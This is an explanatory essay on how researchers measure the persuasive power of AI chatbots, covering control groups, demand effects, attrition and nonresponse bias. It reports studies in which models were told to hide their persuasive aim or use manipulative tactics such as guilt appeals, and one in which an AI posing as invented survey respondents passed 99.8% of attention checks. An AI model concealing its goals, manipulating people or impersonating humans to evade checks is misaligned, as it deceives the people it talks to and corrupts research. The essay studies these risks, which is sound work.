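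If the true effect is 13 points, however, a 20% reduction lowers the estimate by 2.6 points and raises the typical error to 2.7. In large experiments on persuasive chatbots, asking first may therefore make the estimate of the total effect less accurate. A reduction of that size would also mean that published figures are too low. But Jordan and colleagues used brief treatments, such as a single fact or a change of wording, so the same 20% may not apply to a ten-minute conversation.

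The experiment also adds to the evidence that people are poor judges of how their own opinions change. In half of the cases where an answer had changed, the participant said her view had stayed about the same. In another 11%, she reported a change in the wrong direction.

Some researchers instead give everyone both messages in random order and ask for an opinion after each. This saves money, but the first message may still be influencing people when they answer the second question. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that averaging over both rounds gives the right answer only if this carryover is the same on average for both orders. Otherwise, the estimate is off by half the difference between the two average carryovers.

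Suppose chatbot A's arguments still add 4 points after people have gone on to talk to chatbot B, while B's add only 2 points when the order is reversed. The experiment will then understate A's lead by 1 point because A's influence lasts longer. Liu and Zhang endorse such designs in general and found published results fairly robust, but they warn that the usual statistical test for carryover often misses it, so researchers need a good reason to expect equal carryover. An evaluator comparing two chatbots on the same issue will struggle to give such a reason.

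### The control group decides what the effect means

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues mostly compared people who talked to an AI with a control group that received no persuasion. The most persuasive unmodified model in their experiments was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinions 11.8 points further than those of the control group. The difference was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5, 9.1 for Grok 3 and 8.6 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

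The measured effect is smaller when the control group reads an argument. In the same experiments, some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 instead of talking to it. The conversation moved opinions 3.6 points (52%) further than the message, which implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points. GPT-4.5's effect can therefore be correctly reported as 10.5 points, the whole effect of talking to the model, or as 3.6 points, the amount that conversation adds to text.

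Researchers can also compare versions of an AI to learn what makes it persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points. The two versions of GPT-4o, which are probably about the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, so the later stages of training may matter more than size. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

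The survey measures how much people's opinions changed, but not whether the arguments that changed them were true. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to focus on information, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An evaluator worried about deception therefore has to check the claims separately.

#### Human persuaders

A third option is to compare AI with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of their study of canvassers and debaters, reports three experiments on attitudes and a fourth on charitable donations. The attitude experiments cover 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people about ten UK policies. Software assigned each participant to an AI, a human persuader, or a control group that chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. This control is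 stricter than no conversation because it also accounts for any effect of typing to a chatbot for a quarter of an hour.

Participants rated each policy by answering three questions on a 0–100 scale, and the researchers averaged the answers to reduce noise. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The analysis used a fuller version of the equation above, which also accounts for the policy, the individual persuader and how many conversations the participant had already had.

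The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the policies, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The best persuaders in every group except the random members of the public could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with unrelated chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
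|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points in each experiment, but its lead was twice as large over random members of the public as over coached debaters. An evaluator who writes that AI is "more persuasive than humans" should therefore say which humans it was compared with. The experiments used text chat between strangers, and the debaters might do better face to face or with people who already trust them.

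The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited one made about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very closely. This suggests that the AI's lead comes from supplying more material, but the limit changed both length and speed, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

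#### A rival AI

During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned each voter in their study to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) mainly compares voters who talked to AIs on opposite sides.

In the US, people who talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump AI. The corresponding gap for Donald Trump was 2.2 points. Effects were larger in Canada, at 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, at 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

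These gaps combine the effects of two AIs, one arguing for each candidate, so a gap can be larger than the effect of either AI alone. In the pro-Harris group, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points between the first and second answers, so the rest of the 3.1-point gap presumably came from the pro-Trump AI. Campaign news could also have contributed to the 2.1-point rise, though not to the gap between the groups.

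In Canada, Lin and colleagues also tested the AIs with an instruction to avoid facts and evidence. The instruction reduced the pro-Poilievre AI's 9.8-point effect by 6.9 points but made no clear difference for the pro-Carney AI.

Participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This is another difference from the study of expert persuaders, and a reason not to compare the two sets of numbers directly.

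### Why headline figures are hard to compare

A "10-point effect" on opinion is an average shift on a scale, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Everyone may have moved from 40 to 50, or a tenth of the participants may have moved from 0 to 100 while the others stayed put. Lin and colleagues' figures, by contrast, are shares of voters. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that conversation was "52% more persuasive" than a message, the 52% comes from the ratio of two effects.

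Another popular measure is the share of opponents who switch sides. In the study of expert persuaders, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to different groups of humans. This share is easy to understand, but it includes a person who moves from 49 to 51 and leaves out one who moves from 5 to 45. Some opponents near the middle would also switch without any persuasion, because people's answers vary from one survey to the next.

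Results also depend on whose opinions the researchers count. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions they could identify shifted opinion by 15.9 points among all participants and by 26.5 points among those who had initially disagreed. A study that recruits only opponents will therefore tend to report a larger effect than one that recruits everybody, even if both test the same chatbot, because opponents have more room to move towards the position being argued.

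#### The 64.4% figure

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) that GPT-4, when it had personal information about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This figure excludes every case in which the AI and the human were equally persuasive, so it is not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded. Ties are likely because participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale.

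Suppose 1,000 people who debated GPT-4 were each paired with someone who debated a human, and we checked which person in each pair moved further towards their opponent's side. Both columns below would give almost the same headline result.

| | No ties | Mostly ties |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both moved equally | 0 | 900 |
| Pairs in which GPT-4 was more persuasive | 644 | 64 |
| Pairs in which the human was more persuasive | 356 | 36 |
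| GPT-4's share of unequal pairs | 64.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4's average lead, if unequal pairs differ by one point | 0.29 points | 0.03 points |

GPT-4's average lead is ten times as large in the first case as in the second. Without the number of ties and the size of the differences, readers can't convert 64.4% into points and compare it with the results of the other experiments.

#### Averaging across studies

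A meta-analysis tries to overcome these differences by converting every result into a common unit. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. It divided each difference between AI and humans by the standard deviation of the outcome and found an average advantage for AI of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. On a scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, that would be 0.6 points.

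The result compares AI with human persuaders, and both may have been effective, so it does not mean that AI fails to persuade people. The 0.02 is also hard to interpret because it averages different kinds of outcome. Most of the 12 estimates concern attitudes, including both from Salvi and colleagues, but one concerns how often people taking a quiz followed the persuader's advice, and another concerns what people intended to do.

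Two more come from a study of pro-vaccination messages and measure only how effective readers found the messages. Hölbling and colleagues preferred outcomes closer to real changes in belief or behaviour, and used such ratings only when a study reported no such outcome. But dividing a rating by its standard deviation does not make it a measure of persuasion.

The studies also range from single messages by GPT-3 to long conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76% of the variation in the results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. They had too few studies to establish which differences mattered, although the model, subject and format together seemed to explain most of the variation between studies. The average of 0.02 may therefore combine settings in which AI clearly wins with others in which it clearly loses. It includes only studies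 available by May 2025, so it leaves out the later experiments in which AI beat canvassers and champion debaters.

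## Are the changed answers sincere, and do they lead to action?

A participant can change her answer without changing her mind. Suppose our resident rates her support for the speed limit at 50, a chatbot spends ten minutes giving her reasons to support it, and the researchers then ask her again. She can easily guess what answer they hope for. If she says 58 when her honest opinion is 55, the extra 3 points are a demand effect, a change in answers caused by participants guessing what the researchers expect.

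Many researchers try to prevent this by hiding a study's purpose, either by mixing the important question in with others or by giving participants a cover story. Neither works well in studies of persuasive chatbots. Participants learn the topic from the first question, and then the chatbot argues for one side. A few minutes later they answer the same question again, when they may still remember their first answer.

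### Why a control group does not remove demand effects

A control group removes only influences that affect both groups equally. An equation in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) makes this clear. Applied to a chatbot study, it reads:

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the chatbot group − demand effect in the control group

People in the control group do nothing, or chat about a neutral subject such as recycling, so they have no reason to think that anyone wants their support for the speed limit to rise. If the chatbot truly moves people by 5 points and politeness adds another 3, the study reports:

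5 + 3 − 0 = 8 points

Demand effects can even produce a difference where none exists. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth imagine a game in which a participant divides $10 with a stranger. Without demand effects, she would give $4 whether or not the stranger knew about the choice. But when the stranger knows, the participant assumes the researchers want generosity and gives $5. When the stranger doesn't know, she assumes they want selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment records a $5 difference that comes entirely from her guesses about what the researchers want.

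Comparisons between two persuaders are less vulnerable to demand effects. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with canvassers and debaters, they didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Participants who wanted to please the researchers had much the same reason to do so in either case, so most of the effect should cancel out. Some may remain, because the AI wrote far longer messages and may have made its aim more obvious. Still, demand effects cast more doubt on the claim that AI moves people by 13 points than on the claim that it moves them further than debaters do.

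### Telling participants the hypothesis

If participants are eager to help researchers, treatment effects should grow when researchers reveal what they expect. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested this by repeating five well-known experiments in online surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, then said whether they would allow it. Some of them read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech.

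Mummolo and Peterson randomly varied what participants knew beforehand. Depending on the survey, people received no information, a hint, or a plain statement of the hypothesis. Some read that the researchers expected the opposite result. Others read the hypothesis along with an offer of a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported it. The quantity of interest was:

change due to demand = treatment effect among people given the hypothesis − treatment effect among people given no information

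Stating the hypothesis did not increase the treatment effects. On MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased two of them, by 14 and 5 percentage points, though the second increase was of borderline statistical significance. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, the bonus made no detectable difference.

Most participants, then, don't seem to go out of their way to help. But many may simply not have noticed the hypothesis. In the first survey, a plain statement of it raised the share of people who could later pick it from a list by only 14 points in one experiment and 19 in another. Suppose those extra 19% each shifted their answers by 10 points to please the researchers. The measured effect would grow by only:

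0.19 × 10 = 1.9 points

An experiment of this size would probably miss that. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays the same objection from a researcher named Sood, who had studied the quality of MTurk data.

Mummolo and Peterson also looked at people who are good at guessing. Participants who had correctly identified the purpose of one experiment showed a treatment effect about 6 points larger in the next. The difference was not statistically significant, but suppose it was real and came entirely from a wish to please. About 38% of these participants had guessed correctly, so the average effect would be too high by:

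0.38 × 6 ≈ 2.3 points

Mummolo and Peterson conclude that a bias of this size matters only to studies looking for very small effects. But in a persuasive chat, nearly everyone may guess the aim. By the same pessimistic reasoning, the bias would then be 6 points, half of a 12-point effect.

### Pushing answers up and down

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth deliberately created demand effects to see how large they could get, rather than trying to eliminate them. In seven experiments with about 19,000 people, mostly involving economic games, they told some participants that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher number than they normally would, and asked others to choose a lower one in the same way. If these requests push people at least as far as their own wish to please does, the honest answer lies somewhere between the two groups' results.

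An invented example applies this to our chatbot. The figures are average ratings of the speed limit after the conversation.

| | Researchers ask for lower ratings | No request | Researchers ask for higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group | 54 | 57 | 59 |
| Control group | 48 | 50 | 51 |

The ordinary estimate is 57 − 50 = 7 points. To find the lowest plausible effect, we compare the chatbot group's lowest average with the control group's highest. For the highest plausible effect, we do the reverse:

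lowest plausible effect = 54 − 51 = 3 points

highest plausible effect = 59 − 48 = 11 points

The chatbot does persuade people in this example, since even the lower bound is above zero, but its effect could be less than half the ordinary estimate.

Explicit requests can produce very wide bounds. When de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth estimated how much performance pay raises people's effort, their bounds ran from 0.25 to 1.35 standard deviations. Pay clearly raised effort, but a range this wide gives little idea of how much. They then tried a gentler wording that told participants only what the researchers expected. The gap between the upward and downward versions shrank to between about 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations, depending on the task.

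On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, that gap would be 3 to 9 points in each group. If a chatbot's measured effect were 12 points, and ordinary answers lay midway between the pushed ones, the bounds would extend 3 to 9 points on either side of 12, so the effect would still be 3 points in the worst case. This is only a rough guide, because dividing money or working for pay is a different task from rating a policy.

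In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that demand effects probably have a limited impact. They consider good design normally enough to deal with them, and recommend bounds like these where doubts remain.

### From short texts to long conversations

That reassurance is weaker for chatbots. Mummolo and Peterson's participants read short texts, and many forgot or never noticed the hypothesis. Chat participants have to read the arguments and reply to them, so inattention offers less protection. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found some evidence that attentive people respond more strongly to requests. After ten minutes with a friendly, patient chatbot, participants may also feel that disagreeing is rude.

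Politeness is nevertheless a poor explanation for some of the results on AI. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, models told to focus on facts changed people's answers more than models told simply to persuade, although both argued openly for one side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that people who had merely said what researchers wanted to hear would be unlikely to show an effect months later, as some of their participants did. These findings indicate that some of the change was sincere, but not how much.

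### Announcing the chatbot's aim

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a more direct test. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked to GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade. They gave the chatbot the most effective instructions from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which told it to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

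Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers randomly varied what people saw before and during the chat.

| What participants saw | Average change in support (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A notice that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI notice made no meaningful difference, probably because it told people nothing new. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The fuller notice said that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion, which position it would defend, and that it was supposed to hide its goal. The fuller notice reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI notice alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

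The shift fell by half when participants saw an explicit statement of the answer that the chatbot's side wanted. If they had mainly been trying to give that answer, the statement should have increased the shift. People who saw the fuller notice also reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments more often. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they didn't just leave early.

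This is good evidence against simple compliance, but it doesn't rule out other demand effects. The notice revealed the chatbot's goal, but participants may have thought the researchers wanted something different. Someone who reads a prominent warning about manipulation may assume that the study is testing whether warnings work, and give a lower rating to be helpful. Others may have moved towards the chatbot's position but not wanted to admit it. The experiment also had no comparison group without a persuasive chatbot, so the 6.3 points are a change over time rather than a treatment effect.

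The same model with the same instructions looked about half as persuasive when people knew its aim in detail. An evaluator who reports a model's persuasion capability therefore also needs to report what the participants knew about its aim.

### Asking for money

Researchers can also check whether people act differently, such as by giving away money. A participant can add 5 points to a rating just to be polite and lose nothing, but giving away money leaves them with less of it.

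In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm. They chose a cause the firm knew well, Save the Children, for which it had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour and again offered prizes for the best results. They told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

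The 2,888 participants each talked to the AI, a canvasser, or, as a control, an AI that discussed something non-political. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

The ratio is uncertain because it divides by the canvassers' effect, whose 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1. Some of this lead came from persuading more people to give, since the share of donors was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Donors also gave about 13 pence more each, on average, with the AI.

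Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how the conversation had affected them, including whether it had stirred their emotions and helped them make a plan. The researchers suspect that some of these ratings only reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, so the ratings don't show which tactic raised the donations.

A donation of real money can still be insincere. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth asked participants for a favour and found little evidence that people complied less when money was at stake. Some of the donors may therefore have given because they thought the researchers would approve. As with attitudes, this is less of a problem when comparing AI with canvassers, because both asked for the same thing.

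### Signing petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured a more political behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the welfare of pigs, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation, and pressed a button.

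The AI raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation behind the petition about 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They clicked a button to earn money for the organisation 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, although that result depended heavily on a single petition.

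Surprisingly, increases in support for the petition were only weakly correlated with signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 combinations of models and instructions, and 0.18 across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies. If changing minds leads to action, the approaches that raised support most should also have produced the most signatures.

These correlations are very imprecise because they are based on so few combinations. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. So the petition experiments don't show that attitudes and actions are unrelated.

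The best way to change opinions is not always the best way to get signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for raising support, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine all the others, including emotional appeals and specific plans for when and how to act, raised signatures by 23.7 points. An evaluator who compared these strategies only by their effect on attitudes would have underestimated some of the best ways to get people to act.

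The researchers' explanation is that persuading people differs from mobilising them. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and raised signatures mostly among people who already did. Our resident may rate her support for the speed limit at 90 before and after a chat, so the survey shows no change, but sign a petition because the chatbot asked her to. Her neighbour's support may rise from 20 to 35, but if he still has no wish to sign, the petition won't reflect that change.

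Behaviour is therefore an imperfect check on whether changed answers are sincere. Our resident could have signed without changing her opinion, and her neighbour could have reported his honestly even though he didn't sign.

### Google DeepMind's three domains

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions in each of their nine studies, which covered three subjects in each of three countries. In the public policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a civic organisation. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see an adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they compared two food supplements, then could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

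The table compares people who talked to Gemini 3 Pro with people who read one-sided information cards, combining the three countries.

| Subject | Beliefs | Action in principle | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more often with the AI | More people signed the petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Finance | Changed more often with the AI | No clear difference in requests for an adviser | More people staked their bonus |
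| Health | Mixed | No clear difference in requests for an adviser | No clear difference in trial orders |

The health result was mixed because the model told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, while the model not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already held. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, which left the AI less room to do better. "No clear difference" therefore means that the AI did not detectably beat the cards, though it may still have had an effect.

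The petition result is partly a product of the study's design, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people acted on their new beliefs. After the conversation, each participant saw a petition that matched her final opinion. Anyone the AI had failed to win over saw a petition for the other side, and signing it did not count as a success for the AI. An AI that changed more people's stated opinions would therefore collect more signatures for its side, even if it made nobody more willing to sign petitions.

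Participants in India were more likely than others to commit to an action in the policy and health studies, even though the AI strengthened fewer of their existing beliefs. An evaluator who tested only attitudes, or only people in Britain and America, would have missed this.

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only a persuasive goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or produced signatures. Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less success, and disparaging other groups with more. These correlations don't establish causes, since the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

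### What small actions can show

All these actions were small and took place inside paid studies. People who have just received £1 from a researcher may give it away more freely than £1 from their own wallet, and neither gift is strong evidence of whether a chatbot could talk them into a monthly donation. The participants also had to spend several minutes with the AI to complete the study. On a doorstep or a website, many would have left before the AI made its request.

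Google DeepMind's studies are also limited because the organisations, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. This setup protected people from real harm, but it removed an ordinary defence against bad advice. Someone deciding whether to invest real savings could search for the fund's name and find that it doesn't exist.

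### Why a donation is better evidence than a like

A donation of 20 pence can be stronger evidence of sincerity than 20,000 likes, partly because the donor gives up money. Pressing a like button is behaviour too, but someone can like a post for a friend's sake and lose nothing.

How researchers count donations matters more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues specified before collecting any data that they would measure the share of the £1 bonus each person gave, so they couldn't look through clicks, comments and shares afterwards and report whichever looked best. Everyone who finished the experiment faced the same choice, and those who gave nothing counted as zeros, whereas a total of likes leaves out everyone who saw a post and did not react.

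Most important, the researchers had a control group, so they could subtract what people would have given without the AI, which is impossible with a count of likes alone.

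## Who is missing from the data?

Because a total of likes or comments leaves out everyone who didn't react, it resembles a survey that almost nobody answered. Survey researchers call this problem nonresponse, and they have a formula for the error it causes:

respondents' average − population average = covariance of response probability and opinion ÷ average response probability

The covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. Here it is positive if supporters respond more often than opponents, negative if they respond less often, and zero if responding is unrelated to opinion.

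Suppose the road-safety group's post reaches 100,000 people, half of them in favour of the lower speed limit.

| | In favour | Against | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who comment | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Commenters | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Only 25% of the commenters are in favour, compared with 50% of the audience. To get the same error from the formula, count each supporter as 1 and each opponent as 0. The covariance is the average of probability times opinion, minus the product of the two averages:

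covariance = 0.5 × 0.005 − 0.01 × 0.5 = −0.0025

error = −0.0025 ÷ 0.01 = −0.25, or 25 points too low

A larger audience wouldn't make the estimate more accurate. If the post reached ten million people, it would collect 100,000 comments, and 25% of the commenters would still be in favour. But the usual margin of error would shrink from 2.7 points to 0.3, so the estimate would look ten times more precise.

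The commenting rates in this example are close to real ones. In their first Facebook campaign, Donati and Song found that about 0.8% of users in progressive areas commented, compared with about 1.3% in conservative areas. If each area type had supplied half the audience, progressive areas would have produced 38% of the comments. The gap in commenting rates between supporters and opponents could be larger or smaller, because where people live is only a rough guide to what they think.

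### Does a low response rate prove bias?

If a population is evenly split between supporters and opponents, and 1% of each group comments, half the commenters are in favour, which matches the population. A survey with a high response rate can be less accurate. If all the opponents answer it and 60% of the supporters do, the response rate is 80%, but only 37.5% of the answers are in favour.

Groves and Peytcheva (2008) examined 59 studies of nonresponse and, according to the National Academies, found very little correlation between the share of people who did not respond and the size of the resulting bias. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss a set of comments just because 99% of the audience didn't comment.

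The trouble with engagement data is the likely link between reacting and opinion. People ignore surveys for many reasons that have nothing to do with the subject, such as being busy. But someone who comments on a post about speed limits probably does so because she has strong views on speed limits. And when few people respond, even a weak link does a lot of damage, as another way of writing the formula makes clear:

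error = correlation between responding and opinion × √((1 − response rate) ÷ response rate) × standard deviation of opinion

In the example of the 1,000 commenters, the correlation is only −0.05, which most researchers would consider negligible. But with a response rate of 1%, it produces an error of 25 points, compared with about 1 point if the response rate were 80%.

Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found an error of this kind in a survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people gave a much more accurate estimate.

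The 250,000 respondents were about 0.1% of American adults, so the square root in the formula is about 32. A correlation of 0.011 between answering the survey and being vaccinated is then enough to explain the whole error. The survey was about as accurate as a truly random sample of ten people, which would typically have missed by about 15 points.

Bradley and colleagues could measure this error because they had official vaccination figures to compare against. An evaluator has no equivalent record of what a post's audience thinks, so if 25% of commenters are in favour, the evaluator cannot tell how far that is from the share of the whole audience in favour.

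Engagement data may track changes in opinion better than it measures the level of opinion, but a change in who comments can produce the same result as a change in opinion. Suppose an audience is evenly split, and 0.5% of supporters and 1.5% of opponents comment, so 25% of commenters are in favour. If a persuasive post raises support to 60% and these rates stay the same, the share of commenters in favour rises to 33%. It would also rise to 33% if nobody changed their mind but opponents lost interest and only 1% of them commented.

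### Do paid panels give the right effect?

People choose to take part in experiments too, and those who sign up for Prolific may differ from the rest of the country in how much they like speed limits.

This matters less than it would in an opinion poll. Random assignment compares people from the same panel with one another, so the result is a valid estimate of the chatbot's effect on them. The open question is whether the chatbot would have the same effect on everyone else. The first formula answers this if we replace each person's opinion with the effect on that person:

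effect in the panel − effect in the population = covariance of participation probability and individual effect ÷ average participation probability

Suppose a chatbot moves people under 45 by 12 points and older people by 6, and the two groups are equal in size in the population. The average effect in the population is 9 points. In a panel where 80% of members are under 45, the average is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.8 points. If the chatbot moved both groups by 9 points, the panel's average would match the population's regardless of its age mix.

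The evidence from ordinary survey experiments is reassuring. In *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples* (2018), Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix compared the results of 27 experiments, each run on both a nationally representative sample and a convenience sample. The results generally agreed, in large part because most treatments affected different groups by similar amounts.

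Persuasive chatbots may be an exception. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the most persuasive combination moved people who initially disagreed much further than participants as a whole. A panel with an unusual number of opponents would therefore give a misleading average, unless the researchers adjusted for people's first answers. Panel members also have more practice than most people at reading text on a screen and answering questions about it. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) raises a related concern that "professional respondents" who take many surveys may differ from other people. Panels that anyone can join have more of these respondents than panels that invite people at random.

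### When people leave part-way through

Losing participants after random assignment, known as attrition, is more serious because it can bias the comparison between the groups. Suppose the people in our speed-limit study who most dislike the limit got fed up with the chatbot and left, while their counterparts in the control group chatted about recycling and stayed to the end. The remaining chatbot group would be more favourable to the limit than the control group, even if the chatbot had persuaded nobody. The posts that disappeared from the Zurich experiment after the AI had commented on them could have biased its results in the same way.

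A method from labour economics puts bounds on the bias that missing people can cause. Lee (2008) developed it in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study Job Corps, an American training programme for poor young people. Researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and the programme affected who had a job.

Here is how the method works with ten people in each group of the speed-limit study. All ten in the control group finish, and rate the limit at:

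10, 18, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 82, 90 (average 50)

Only eight people in the chatbot group finish, and their average is 62. The simple comparison gives an effect of 12 points, but the control group contains some people who would have quit if they had met the chatbot. Their share is:

share to remove = (higher completion rate − lower completion rate) ÷ higher completion rate

= (100% − 80%) ÷ 100% = 20%

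So two of the ten people in the control group have no counterparts among the finishers in the chatbot group. We don't know which two, so we try both extremes.

| People removed from the control group | Average of the other eight | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The two lowest (10 and 18) | 59 | 62 − 59 = 3 points |
| The two highest (82 and 90) | 41 | 62 − 41 = 21 points |

Ignoring random error, the effect is between 3 and 21 points. In this example, the people who quit were opponents, so the true effect is probably near the lower end.

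These bounds are often far narrower than those from filling in the missing answers with the most extreme values possible. Using extreme values, the estimated effect of Job Corps on wages four years after people applied ranged from −75% to +80%. Lee's method narrowed the range to between −3.7% and +11.2%, even after allowing for chance.

Small differences in completion rates can still matter. If researchers have to remove 5% of a group whose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the bounds extend about 3.3 points either side of the simple estimate. Measuring each person's change from their first answer, instead of their final rating, reduces this to about 2 points if the two answers have a correlation of 0.8. The bounds around a 10-point effect would still exclude zero, but those around the 0.43-point benefit from personalisation in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues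 would not.

The bounds apply only to people who would have finished the study whichever group they were assigned to. They give no estimate for the people who quit, who may be the hardest to persuade.

The method also assumes that the chatbot affects completion in one direction only. For example, it may drive some people away, but then it must not keep anyone who would have abandoned the chat about recycling. If that assumption holds and both groups finish at the same rate, attrition causes no bias. If it fails, equal rates can hide bias, because the chatbot may have lost opponents while the recycling chat lost an equal number of supporters. Lee suggests a partial test, checking whether the finishers in the two groups had similar characteristics at the start. In persuasion studies, the participants' first answers are ideal for this check.

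The best protection against missing data is to keep people in the study. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, people who disliked the chatbot could end the chat early and still be paid, so they had less reason to leave the study before the final question.

### When an AI answers the survey

A participant can also be missing from data that appear complete, if an AI fills in the survey for her. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that used OpenAI's o4-mini to complete surveys. It answered as invented Americans of a given age, education and political party, and kept a record of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots.

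Westwood also gave the program an experiment that Mummolo and Peterson had repeated with real people. Participants say whether they would support a US strike on another country, which is a democracy in one version of the question and not in the other. The program correctly guessed the direction of the researchers' hypothesis in over 84% of trials, and its answers fitted the hypothesis much better than people's did.

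| | Support for striking a non-democracy | Support for striking a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 41% | 9 points |
| AI respondents | 57% | 23% | 34 points |

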